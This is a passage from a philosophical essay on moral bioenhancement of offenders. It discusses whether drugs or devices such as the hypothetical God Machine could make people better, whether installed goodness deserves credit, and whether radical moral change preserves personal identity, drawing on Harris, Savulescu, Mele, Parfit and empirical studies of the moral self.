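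He also doubts that any drug could weaken only the feelings that should be weakened. People ought to feel a strong aversion to someone who has tortured a person they love. A drug that dulled a man's aversion to foreigners might also dull his aversion to such a torturer.

Douglas replied that a treatment can weaken a feeling without addressing its cause. Painkillers relieve pain without curing the injury. Therapists can reduce a fear of spiders by gradual exposure, even if the patient still believes the spiders are poisonous. Douglas also cited psychological studies in which people's automatic racial bias was unrelated to whether they believed racial stereotypes. His example is James, a district judge who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that feelings from his childhood still incline him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants, and he could take a drug that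 would weaken those feelings.

Such a drug may not be entirely imaginary. Savulescu and colleagues report that propranolol, a common heart drug, reduced implicit racial bias in their own research. But they measured bias with a psychological test, and a judge could score better on it without passing fairer sentences.

Harris and Douglas both seem right, but about different people. James has already rejected racism, and more education would teach him little. The believer's hostility is part of a doctrine he will defend in argument. If a drug calmed his disgust, he might go on killing out of duty. Savulescu and colleagues note that some Nazis described having to overcome their revulsion at killing Jews, and a drug that weakened this revulsion would have made the killing easier. Douglas concedes that people could mistake a harmful change for a moral improvement, as Himmler might have done with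 a drug that suppressed his sympathy for Jews.

Education may also have achieved less than Harris supposes. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu suspect that anti-racism is often superficial and hides a xenophobia that breaks out when conditions worsen, as it did in the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. If so, education may have changed what people say more than what they feel. But propaganda also helped prepare those massacres, which suggests that false beliefs played a part too.

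Some followers of Kant would object that only reasoning has moral value, so changing people's feelings cannot make them morally better. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* points out that even they could accept some of these drugs, because anger and prejudice cloud people's reasoning. Another Kantian objection is that a new motive can be no better than the motive for acquiring it. Douglas answers with the case of a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally. His fellow protesters' conduct sickens him, the Jewish onlookers impress him, and he goes home with much less aversion to Jews. His motives have improved, although he went for racist reasons. By the same reasoning, a prisoner who took a drug only to get out sooner could still end up with better motives.

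### Direct and indirect enhancement

Harris objects to direct moral enhancement, which changes feelings or motives without first improving the person's thinking. As Douglas observes, Harris would accept a drug that reduced xenophobia by making people think more clearly. This is indirect enhancement, which improves people's thinking and leaves them to reach their own conclusions. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* suggests that indirect methods could preserve the disagreement that moral progress depends on, and would be less likely to leave people with attitudes they do not understand.

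This distinction does not separate drugs from older methods. Douglas describes a man who keeps cheating on his partners. To avoid temptation, he tells his friends that he will never again go to a certain bar, so that he would be embarrassed to be seen there. Someone else sets her television to flash images of poverty too briefly for her to notice, hoping to feel more sympathy for the poor. Both change their feelings directly, without a drug. Few people would criticise the man for avoiding the bar, so directness by itself can hardly be the problem.

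How far the person takes part in the change may matter more. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that interventions aimed at attitudes bypass reasoning and reduce the person to a "passive recipient", even when he has agreed to them. Therapy and adult education usually require involvement and effort. An article published by IEET, an emerging-technology institute, draws on Kant to argue that the moral worth of an act depends partly on how the person came to do it. An act that follows from deliberation would then be worth more than the same act produced by a change of mood.

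A related objection is that a pill doesn't give anyone a reason to be good. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who contrasts someone who takes a pill with someone who reads Tolstoy. The reader arguably learns reasons to be less judgemental, while the person who takes the pill only feels differently. The paper replies that a person might do both, taking a pill that helps him learn from the book. Earp and his co-authors similarly want drugs to help people learn about morality without determining what they conclude.

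Savulescu and colleagues give an example in which a change in feeling helps someone see reasons to act. Sarah, a London lawyer, would rather spend a spare hour with her friends than on unpaid work for clients. She takes a drug that makes her more interested in other people's suffering and better able to imagine it. She starts to see the clients as confused people who cannot afford justice, and gives up the hour to help them. If asked why, she could point to the clients and what would happen to them without her, whereas Jack, the prisoner with the chip, could give no such answer. This difference is separate from whether an intervention takes away the freedom to do wrong.

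The callous man might need a direct change before an indirect one could work, because a reader who feels nothing for the characters is unlikely to learn much from a novel about suffering. The believer needs help with his thinking, but active methods require his cooperation, and he sees nothing wrong with how he thinks.

### Is more of a good trait always better?

Savulescu and colleagues describe an experiment with oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, breastfeeding and bonding. An investor decided how much money to give a trustee, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. Investors who had inhaled oxytocin gave more than those who had inhaled a placebo. Increasing this kind of trust seems good, but in later experiments by De Dreu and colleagues, oxytocin seemed to increase cooperation only with people participants saw as members of their own group, and it may have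 reduced cooperation with outsiders.

If this effect holds outside the laboratory, oxytocin would be the wrong drug for the believer, who is already loyal to his comrades and ruthless towards everyone else. Persson and Savulescu think the problem extends beyond oxytocin, because humans evolved a sense of justice that they apply largely to their own group. Strengthening a person's existing moral feelings may therefore also strengthen the bias towards their own group.

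The evidence on serotonin is ambiguous in another way. In an experiment that Savulescu and colleagues describe, people who had taken citalopram, an SSRI, divided money more equally. In another study, people with reduced levels of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, were more likely to reject offers they thought unfair. Savulescu and colleagues infer that SSRIs may make people less ready to object to unfair treatment, and so easier to exploit.

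The right amount of a trait also depends on who has it and what he is doing. Douglas points out that strong sympathy for victims suits a charity worker better than a judge, who has to hear criminal cases impartially. The same dose could therefore improve one person and make another worse.

Good traits don't always produce better results than bad ones. Wasserman (2013), in *When bad people do good things*, suggests that people with serious moral defects may be the best at many kinds of valuable work, from removing tumours to negotiating treaties. For example, a surgeon might operate better because his patients' fear doesn't move him. Wasserman thinks we should identify moral defects independently of their results, so he does not conclude that this coldness is a virtue. He thinks we should accept that curing some moral defects might make the world worse.

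The believer is the opposite of this surgeon. His courage and unselfishness would be admirable in a better cause, but they help make him so dangerous. If he became lazy and cowardly, he would probably kill fewer people, but nobody would call that a moral improvement. This is a problem for anyone who judges a moral enhancement by conduct alone, because making him less dangerous might worsen his character in some respects.

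### Cleverer offenders

Harris's preference for better thinking has become popular. Shaw reports a growing consensus that the most defensible moral enhancement would improve people's cognition and self-control, because it would leave them to make their own moral judgements. Candidates include modafinil and methylphenidate, drugs that can improve attention and working memory. But Shaw calls cognitive enhancement a "double-edged sword", because the abilities people use in moral reasoning can also help them commit crimes.

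A better memory and better logic would help someone plan a complicated fraud or avoid arrest. Understanding other people's points of view might lead an offender to pity his victims, or it might help him deceive them. Stronger willpower could help him resist his conscience as well as temptation. Even correcting an error of judgement could do harm. A man just out of prison may overestimate his chances of being caught again because he remembers his arrest vividly. If he learned to estimate the risk accurately, he might be less afraid to reoffend.

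Shaw acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that cognitive enhancers make offenders worse. The lower conviction rates in the Swedish studies of ADHD medicines suggest the opposite, although those studies did not look separately at callous people or ideological killers. Shaw thinks that amoral and ideological offenders are the most likely to misuse better cognition, and that negligent, impaired and weak-willed offenders would be safer candidates. Her examples of rehabilitation that may have backfired come from talking therapies. A 2017 Ministry of Justice study found that men who had taken part in the main treatment programme for sex offenders in England and Wales were more likely to reoffend than similar men who had not, although its limitations may have biased the result.

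She would reduce the risk by choosing candidates individually, combining the drug with moral dialogue, and supporting offenders after their release. These precautions seem sensible for someone who already has some wish to behave well, but they would do less for the believer. Better reasoning might help him find the flaw in his doctrine, but it would help him plan attacks in the meantime, and stronger willpower would make it easier to ignore any pity he felt. Even if greater intelligence tends to correct bad values, it might not correct his before he carries out an attack.

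Harris argued against tampering with emotions on the grounds that the traits that lead to wickedness are also necessary for virtue. Shaw's examples suggest that the same is true of reasoning. Improving a person's thinking may still be the better method for other reasons, but Harris's objection applies to it too.

### Taking abilities away

If greater ability makes some offenders more dangerous, a state might consider reducing it. In *Cognitive Diminishments and Crime Prevention*, Holmen (2022) asks whether a court could ever permissibly order this for gifted offenders. His example is the hacker Hamza Bendelladj, who with an accomplice, Aleksandr Panin, created malware that let criminals steal from bank accounts, which neither man could have done without unusual skill. Holmen puts the losses at close to a billion dollars.

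Holmen distinguishes between a general capacity, such as concentration, and a learned ability, such as complex mathematics. Nobody can yet remove either on purpose, but he gives reasons to think it may become possible. Some patients treated with SSRIs have trouble concentrating. Damage to the back of the left hemisphere can cause pure alexia, in which people lose the ability to read, and some lose nothing else. He argues that several objections, including some based on autonomy, do not rule out removing a capacity or ability, but he does not say that doing so would be justified all things considered.

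Holmen aims only to prevent crime and the harm it does. A hacker who had lost his mathematical ability might still want the money as much as before, and care as little about the people he had robbed. He might also turn to a cruder crime that needed no mathematics.

The choice between removing a capacity and removing an ability also affects how good an offender is or can become. Holmen accepts that a man who could not concentrate would find it harder to examine his desires and bring them into line with what he wants on reflection. An offender needs to do this to reform himself, so damaging his concentration could make him safer but less able to become good. Removing a narrow skill would leave him roughly as good or bad as he was.

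### What would count as evidence that someone had become good?

Good behaviour is some evidence of goodness, but people can behave well for many reasons. As *Rage against the authority machines* argues, neither rewards and punishments nor conformity to moral norms is enough to make someone a better moral agent. An assessor would need to find out what was producing the good behaviour and whether it would continue if circumstances changed.

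One way to find out is to see how the person behaves in new situations. Jack's chip prevents the act the surgeons designed it to prevent. If he had come to understand why that act was wrong, he should also avoid ways of hurting children that nobody had thought to prevent. Similarly, someone assessing the impulsive man would want to know whether he had stopped bullying his family as well as hitting strangers.

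How people behave when nobody is watching is more revealing than how they behave in front of a probation officer, but it is harder to study. The degarelix trial asked men what they would do if they could easily avoid being caught. That is the right question, but a man may lie or be wrong about himself. Secret observation would give better evidence, but it would mean deceiving people who had agreed to treatment.

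It also matters whether the person gives anything up. Harris quotes George Bernard Shaw's definition of virtue as "insufficient temptation". A man who has lost his sexual desire sacrifices nothing by leaving children alone, so his restraint is weak evidence of good character. His decision to have the injection may be much stronger evidence. If he asked for it to protect children, and accepted that it might make him ill, he was already acting well and making a sacrifice to do so.

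Finally, he should be able to give reasons for his conduct that concern the people it affects. A simple reason is enough, such as that he couldn't just leave an injured stranger in the road. But a callous man can learn what to say, and Elizabeth Shaw notes that therapies meant to increase empathy have made some offenders worse, possibly by making them more manipulative. The changed person's reasons are therefore credible only if he also acts on them when they count against his own interests.

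The believer has probably always been kind to his own side, so more kindness to them would prove nothing. It would be better evidence if he hid a former enemy, knowing his comrades would punish him for it, and could explain why that person's life mattered. This test is demanding, and failing it would not show that he was worse than other people. Douglas observes that ordinary people, who were just not as moral as they might have been, made many of history's atrocities possible.

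## Does goodness count if someone else installed it?

Suppose the believer hides a former enemy from his comrades and can explain why the man's life matters. But he does so only because surgeons altered his brain a week earlier without asking him. Some philosophers would deny him any credit for the rescue, and some would doubt that he had become virtuous at all.

### The freedom to fall

Harris made the best-known argument for this view. He takes its central image from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris reasons roughly as follows:

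1. Knowing what is good is different from doing it. Someone who knows what is good still has to choose it.
2. Doing good is a choice only if the person could have chosen to do wrong.
3. Virtue depends on such choices. As Harris puts it, "There is no virtue in doing what you must."
4. An intervention that makes wrongdoing impossible takes away the choice.
5. It therefore takes away the virtue as well.

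He also thinks freedom is at least as precious as life, and he hopes he would have the courage to refuse survival if it meant losing his freedom. He doesn't object to moral improvement itself. He recommends teaching children not to hurt others and to imagine being treated the way they treat other people, presumably because a child brought up this way can still choose badly.

Savulescu and colleagues compare this with a well-known defence of belief in God, which holds that a good God might permit evil because the freedom to do evil is worth the resulting harm. Harris therefore has to show that moral enhancement would remove this freedom, and that losing it would be worse than the crimes enhancement would prevent. The loss is hard to weigh because, as *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* argues, Harris is unclear about why the freedom matters and how it relates to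 responsibility, praise and virtue. He does say that both autonomy and virtue depend on it, but these are different losses, since a man who had never done anything virtuous could still lose his autonomy.

The fourth step applies to hardly any existing treatment. Degarelix and sertraline, for example, left the men who took them able to offend. Douglas accepts that people may already have the capacity to be moral, and points out that temptation often stops them from using it properly. A drug that reduced the impulsive man's anger would help him use this capacity, but he would still be able to hit someone.

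### A machine that prevents murder

Other philosophers have imagined an intervention that really would make some wrongs impossible. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson 2012) proposed the thought experiment, and *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) defended it against Harris. The God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It doesn't intervene in petty theft or tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only if it prevents something worse. But when someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future. They ask whether anything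 could justify the revulsion most people feel at the thought of it.

Suppose a man decides one night to strangle his wife. The machine changes his mind and he goes to bed. His wife keeps her life and loses nothing. He loses the ability to murder her, along with some knowledge of himself. He believes he changed his own mind, so he will feel little remorse and see no reason to get help. If the machine acts just before people decide, he also loses the chance to stop himself, as some would-be killers presumably do. But he has not become a murderer and will not spend decades in prison.

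People who never think of killing anyone may lose something too. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks us to imagine that officials have secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out, but you are proud of a freedom you no longer have. Or suppose the machine erased your knowledge of Italian while you slept. It would have wronged you even if you never needed to speak Italian again.

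These examples show that a person can lose a freedom without noticing. But people are entitled to travel and to speak Italian, whereas Persson and Savulescu deny that the right to autonomy includes a right to commit atrocities. The innocent person under the God Machine has lost an ability, but it is much less clear that he has lost anything he was entitled to.

Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, raises a different worry based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree. People could therefore be unfree under the God Machine even though it would intervene only when they chose to act immorally.

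Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine prevents. But they would make the ban on killing and torturing innocent people permanent, and have the machine stop any assembly members about to lift it. Nobody could overrule the machine on those points, which is close to what Sparrow fears. Harris doubts that a machine able to make such judgements would stick to its instructions, because it would have to think for itself. It might conclude, for example, that sight leads people into temptation and arrange for all future children to be born blind.

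The fear of an unaccountable machine is a good reason not to build one, but it has little to do with virtue. The same fear would apply to a machine that controlled people by locking doors.

### The victim's freedom

Harris also objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, and that nothing a torturer learns is worth what his victim suffers. They quote Ivan Karamazov in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple's abuse of their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

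Murder destroys freedom as well as life. If the husband had strangled his wife, she would have lost every choice she had left to make. Harris says he would rather die than give up his freedom, but he is speaking about his own life. A murder victim loses her life, without her consent, for the sake of someone else's freedom.

### People who could never do it

Most people are physically able to torture a child, but their character makes them unable to bring themselves to do it. Savulescu and colleagues say that wrongdoing would be impossible in the same sense for someone made virtuous by a drug, and that this person would be no less free than people who are already virtuous. For example, they think women are on average more empathetic than men and more willing to make sacrifices, yet nobody concludes that women are less free. Persson and Savulescu report that Harris agrees about this.

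The example raises a problem for the second and third steps of Harris's argument. If virtue required a real possibility of torturing the child, a woman would become less virtuous as her character improved and that possibility became more remote.

Harris could answer that the kind woman cannot torture a child because of what she cares about, whereas the husband wanted to kill his wife and something outside him prevented it. That seems right, but it changes the objection to one about where the restraint comes from. A restraint can come from a person's own values even if it leaves her no alternative.

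Savulescu and colleagues also offer an argument meant to hold whatever the truth about free will. If earlier causes determine everything people do but people are still free, a drug that gives them better motives leaves them as free as before. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, no drug can guarantee that they will choose well, so they remain free to choose badly. This argument works for drugs that change motives but not for the God Machine, which can wait until someone has freely decided to kill and then cancel the decision.

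### Could she have done otherwise, and was it her doing?

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle that people are responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it. Persson and Savulescu adapt his challenge to a woman with a mechanism in her brain that will make her decide to do the right thing if she starts to decide to do something wrong. She weighs the reasons and decides to do right, so the mechanism never operates. Although she could not have decided otherwise, she decided for exactly the reasons that would have moved her without the mechanism, so it is hard to see why having it should deprive her of credit.

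Harris calls this use of Frankfurt's cases "highly controversial" and cites an older example from John Locke. A man stays in a room to talk to someone, unaware that the door is locked. He stays voluntarily, but Locke says he is not at liberty to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that he is not free to leave but insist that he freely stays. Whether he freely stays seems to matter more when giving him credit. If he stayed to comfort a sick friend, the friend should thank him whether or not the door was locked.

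Some critics of Frankfurt reply that the woman had an alternative, because she could have started to decide badly and set off the mechanism. But if such a small alternative is enough for responsibility, people under the God Machine have it too, so the reply doesn't help Harris. Harris also thinks that Frankfurt's view would refute the principle that people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. Persson and Savulescu answer that the woman is able to do what she ought to do and lacks only the ability to do otherwise.

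If Frankfurt is right, almost everyone would keep full credit for not committing murder under the God Machine, because the machine would never need to stop them. The husband would get none, since the machine did stop him. Persson and Savulescu accept that such a mechanism is not a moral enhancement, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right.

Having alternatives is therefore different from being the author of an act, which means acting from one's own reasons and values. The woman with the idle mechanism was the author of her decision even though she had no alternative. It also seems possible to have alternatives without being the author. Surgeons might give a man new values overnight but leave him able to act against them. If he acted on those values, they might not really be his.

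### The cruel man who wakes up kind

*Manipulated Agents*, Wenzel's review of the philosopher Alfred Mele's 2019 book of the same name, describes two of Mele's stories. Sally has always been good and Chuck has always been bad. In one story, manipulators give Sally values like Chuck's, and the next day she does something terrible. In the other, they give Chuck values like Sally's, and he does something good. Mele and Wenzel both think that Sally deserves no blame and Chuck deserves no praise, even though a person who had always held the same values would deserve blame or praise for the same act.

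Frankfurt would disagree. He held that if someone acts on a desire wholeheartedly, and it fits with the rest of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". On that view, Chuck deserves credit for his first kind act. *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, a commentary on Mele's book, suggests that such a reversal might lessen a person's blame, but that we should explain away the intuition that it removes all blame. If the same is true of praise, Chuck would deserve some credit on the first morning, though less than Sally.

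Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates the condition that he draws from such stories. A person is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

- For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do that kind of thing.
- He was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values and made the act attractive.
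- Because of the change, he either cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or can do so only by drawing on other values that the manipulators gave him.

Chuck's first kind act seems to fit this description, but few realistic cases would. The man with unwanted urges asked for his injection, and his values were already sound. The callous man may have felt an occasional wish to help someone. If he was born callous, he may never have been responsible for his old values, and then Mele's condition gives no reason to deny him credit for his new ones. He may still not deserve credit, because the condition describes only one way of losing it.

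Consent matters because it can make the change partly the person's own doing. Savulescu and colleagues compare voluntary use of a device like the God Machine to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Although he struggled against the ropes when he heard them, he had chosen to be tied up.

The size of the change matters too. Mele describes a man, Phil, who gives time and money to good causes but believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the belief that people sometimes do. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, but this time thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects most readers to find it hard to deny that Phil is responsible for his good deed, since he was already generous before the surgery and it changed only his belief about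 praise and blame.

Mele's condition covers only "very recent" manipulation, so it does not settle whether Chuck deserves credit for kind acts a year later. There is a good case that he does. On the first morning, he acts on values he has never examined or tested. Over the following months, he may lose money and some of his old friends by being kind, and carry on anyway. He may decide that some of his new values are sentimental and drop them. If he still visits a sick neighbour on evenings when he would rather stay at home, he does so partly because of things he has done since the operation, such as making promises and forming habits.

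Chuck made each of those choices with the values he was given, but people who had a kind upbringing also began with values that somebody else gave them.

### Nobody chooses an upbringing

Parents shape their children's desires with stories, praise and punishment long before the children can agree to it. Savulescu and colleagues ask why it should matter if a drug did the same. They argue that if a pill made someone imagine other people's lives as vividly as a novel can, it would take away no more freedom than the novel does.

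Upbringing does differ from an overnight operation, because it takes years and the child argues, disobeys and tests what he hears. A quick operation allows none of this beforehand, although the person may do some of it afterwards, as Chuck did. Mele's condition suggests a more important difference. Parents help to form a child's first values, and don't normally overturn values he was already responsible for.

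Mele is not convinced that people need any history of their own to deserve credit. He imagines Athena, who is created by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values that she can give up. If such a being is possible, he thinks, she could be responsible for her first action. On this view, unchosen values don't rule out responsibility, and the problem in Chuck's case is that the manipulators overrode the person he already was.

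The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue that nobody deserves blame if earlier causes determine everything we do. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly control Plum's reasoning. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, strict training in his home and community makes him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame even in the fourth case.

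The same reasoning would apply to praise. If it is sound, and earlier causes do determine what we do, then neither Chuck nor Sally deserves credit for being kind, so installed goodness would have no special defect.

Mele's condition gives a way to resist the step from the first case to the later ones, but it doesn't settle every case. Wenzel describes another of Mele's examples, in which a being called Diana creates a human embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will commit a particular crime thirty years later. Ernie has no earlier values for anyone to override. Some people still hesitate to blame him, and Mele has not decided whether he is responsible. Anyone who hesitates should presumably also hesitate to praise a man whom Diana designed to be kind.

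### What Kant's claim rules out

Kant thought nobody could make another person virtuous. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he says everyone has a duty to pursue two ends, their own perfection and other people's happiness. He deliberately leaves out other people's perfection. A person perfects himself by setting his own ends according to his own idea of duty, so it would be contradictory for anyone else to have a duty to do this for him. *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love*, a discussion of Kant's ethics, connects this with the importance Kant placed on self-government.

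If Kant is right, surgeons could not produce the callous man's virtue, and no government could have a duty to make its citizens virtuous. But both could still help. A drug might remove an obstacle such as uncontrollable anger, and an operation might one day restore a damaged capacity to care about others. In both cases the patient would still have to decide what to do. If Kant's claim ruled out this kind of help, it would also rule out most of what parents and teachers do.

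The claim does not forbid interventions to protect other people either. When the God Machine stops the husband, protecting his wife's life justifies this, if anything does, and nobody needs to aim at his perfection. Kant's point is that one person can't do another's moral work. An attempt to do it would fail, but whether it would also wrong the patient is a separate question.

### Credit and worth

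Suppose Mele is right that the believer, who was responsible for his old values until surgeons reversed them last week without his consent, deserves no credit for hiding his former enemy. The enemy is still alive because of him, and he acted for a good reason, which was that the man's life mattered. In that respect he is a better agent than he was before the surgery, even if the improvement is not his achievement. People often admire a naturally gentle person without supposing that she made herself gentle.

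The operation also didn't deprive him of credit he would otherwise have earned, because without it he would probably have handed the man over or killed him. But an operation could deprive someone of an achievement if he was slowly changing his mind and might have reformed by himself. That is a reason to let him try, provided nobody else is in danger while he does.

The surgeons may still have wronged the believer, depending on what rights he has over his own body and mind, and his lack of credit does not settle whether they did. Someone who drags a drunk driver out of his car also prevents him from choosing to stop. The driver deserves no praise for avoiding an accident, but the accident was still worth preventing, and few people would say he had a right to drive on.

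## Is the person who results still the same person?

The argument about Chuck's credit depends on his being the same person after he went to bed cruel and woke up kind. If the man who woke up was someone else, the manipulators did something much worse to Chuck than change his values, and a judge who jailed the new man for Chuck's crimes would be punishing the wrong person.

People use "the same person" in at least three senses. The first is numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. It is all or nothing and doesn't depend on similarity, so twins who look exactly alike are still two people, and an old man is the same individual as the boy he once was even if they have little in common. The second is psychological connectedness, which is the number and strength of the direct mental links between a person at two times, such as remembering what he did, carrying out what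 he planned and keeping his values. It therefore comes in degrees. The third is a person's own sense of who he is. A man who says after a divorce that he is no longer the person he was is using this third sense, and he still expects to owe the taxes he owed before.

### A man who keeps his memories and loses his cruelty

Suppose surgeons take away a man's cruelty and leave his memories intact. On a bodily theory, a person is a living human organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The man is therefore still the same person, and would be even if the surgeons had also erased his memories.

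According to psychological theories, survival depends on the mind. In the best-known version, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, a person survives if overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires connect him with his earlier self. This man survives on Parfit's theory too, because he has lost one trait and kept most of these links. But he is somewhat less connected to his earlier self than he would otherwise be, and Parfit thought that connectedness mattered more than numerical identity.

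Narrative theories concern the story by which a person makes sense of his life, and they may give different answers for two men who have had the same operation. The man with unwanted urges could say that he had finally got rid of something he always hated. If the believer, who has built his life around a cause, lost his faith in it overnight, he would remember the killings but might no longer understand why he had taken part. That would be a serious disruption, but it need not mean he had ceased to exist. In *A Note on Psychological Continuity Theories of Identity and Neurointerventions*, Holmen (2022) takes from the philosopher Marya Schechtman the question of which traits make someone who he is, and treats it as separate from the question of numerical identity.

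### How much change would amount to killing?

This man survives on all three theories, but they differ on whether a person would survive more thorough changes. The philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues that pervasive enough changes to a person's moral traits would destroy that person, so that "moral enhancement can kill". Holmen points out that this worry makes sense only on a psychological theory, since the organism is still alive.

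By Parfit's rough threshold, a person today is strongly connected to a person yesterday if there are at least half as many direct psychological links between them as there are from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person. In his view, a person survives as long as an unbroken chain of these strong connections continues from day to day.

Nobody knows how to count mental links, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the threshold. Suppose an ordinary person has 1,000 links from one day to the next, including 100 values and 450 memories. Strong connectedness then requires 500 links.

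| What the surgeons change | Links lost overnight | Links left | Strongly connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All his values | 100 | 900 | Yes |
| All his values and memories, in one night | 550 | 450 | No |
| His values, then his memories a week later | 100, then 450 | 900, then 550 | Yes, both times |

On Parfit's theory, a man who loses only his values loses a tenth of his links and easily survives. If the surgeons also erase his memory that night, he falls below the threshold, and somebody else wakes up. But if they wait a week between the two operations, he survives both, because by the second operation his new values link each day to the next as the old ones did, and he has 1,000 links again.

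Holmen uses this feature of the theory to answer the charge of killing. He imagines an offender with four groups of psychological features, each accounting for a quarter of the links. Replacing all four groups at once ends the offender's existence, but replacing them one at a time never breaks the chain, even though it produces exactly the same mind. A state that wanted to transform an offender completely could therefore avoid killing him by spreading out the interventions.

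Holmen does not conclude that the state may do this. He thinks his argument makes it more pressing to ask which radical changes are permissible even when the person survives. He also notes that if the changes are made slowly, the offender might seriously hurt other prisoners between sessions.

An offender who dreaded a single operation would probably take little comfort from having the same changes made week by week. By the end, nobody would remember his life or want what he had wanted. The final man would have just as few direct links to the original on either schedule, so if connectedness is what matters, the offender would lose just as much. A slower change would still let him object halfway through and give him time to make sense of what was happening to him. But those are reasons for going slowly with any drastic treatment, whether or not a faster one would count as killing.

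No existing treatment comes close to the threshold. Holmen says that drugs that reduce libido or aggression would not affect numerical identity on their own. He mentions early signs that more may become possible, including a study in which magnetic stimulation changed people's political and religious beliefs and another in which researchers implanted a memory in sleeping mice. The first finding needs confirmation, and implanting a memory in a mouse is far from replacing half a human mind. For now, the objection that treatment kills the original person is not a reason to reject any treatment that courts use.

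### Does counting links miss what matters?

In the table, a man's cruelty has no more weight than a few memories of driving to work. A defender of counting could reply that cruelty affects so much else, including what he plans, whom he sees and what he finds funny, that removing it would break far more than 100 links. That may be true of some people, but a value might still matter more than its share of the total.

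One of Parfit's examples suggests that losing one's ideals can matter to identity even when many other psychological links remain. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document. He presumably still remembers his youth and their marriage, but she might feel that agreeing would betray the man she married. Parfit did not claim that the older man was numerically a different person.

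Giving central values more weight would explain her reaction, but then someone has to decide which values are central. The Russian chose his own. If the callous man could do the same, he might say that his callousness is a minor trait and that his love of chess makes him who he is, but his family might disagree.

### How much do people think a moral change alters someone?

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online experiments to find out which parts of the mind people regard as most essential to identity. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who needs replacement brain tissue after a car accident. Each participant read one of five outcomes and rated how much they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no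 longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

The second experiment is closer to brain intervention. Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently removed only one trait, and to rate how much the person would change, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). Removing psychopathy scored 73.6% on average and removing criminality 64.8%, while removing the knowledge of how to ride a bike scored 20.4%. Moral traits averaged 60.7% and memories 39.2%, although traumatic memories, at 65.5%, scored higher than most moral traits.

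The other experiments concerned a soul that moves to another body, reincarnation, and a friend who has changed over 40 years. Moral traits came first in all of them. The result seems robust, since Lee and Feldman (2025) report in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* that other researchers have replicated it.

*Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of this research, reports that people who score higher on a non-clinical measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight when judging identity, and sometimes none. If this is also true of severely callous people, the callous man may be less inclined than his doctors to think that losing his callousness would make him a different person.

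### Changes for the better and changes for the worse

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He survived, but his character deteriorated so much that people who knew him reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". Writers often cite him to show that a large enough change in character seems to end a person's identity. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) suspected that people would judge the case differently if the accident had made him kinder.

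He randomly assigned 140 people to read one of two versions of the story. In one, a very kind Phineas became cruel and enjoyed harming people. In the other, a very cruel Phineas became kind and enjoyed helping them. Participants then read a disagreement between Art, who thinks one person has changed, and Bart, who thinks the original man no longer exists. They answered from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a modest but statistically significant difference.

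Tobia found the same pattern with another 140 people, using the story of the Russian nobleman. The average was 3.63 in Parfit's version and 2.85 in a version where the young man opposed giving away the land and later wanted to. All four averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, so even when a kind man started to enjoy hurting people, participants on the whole leaned towards thinking that he was still the same person.

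One possible explanation is that people believe everyone is good deep down, so someone who improves seems to become more himself. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this in 2014, and Lee and Feldman repeated two of their experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about people whose conduct had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, such as switching kinds of computer. They attributed each change to the person's true self, to a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or to neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones.

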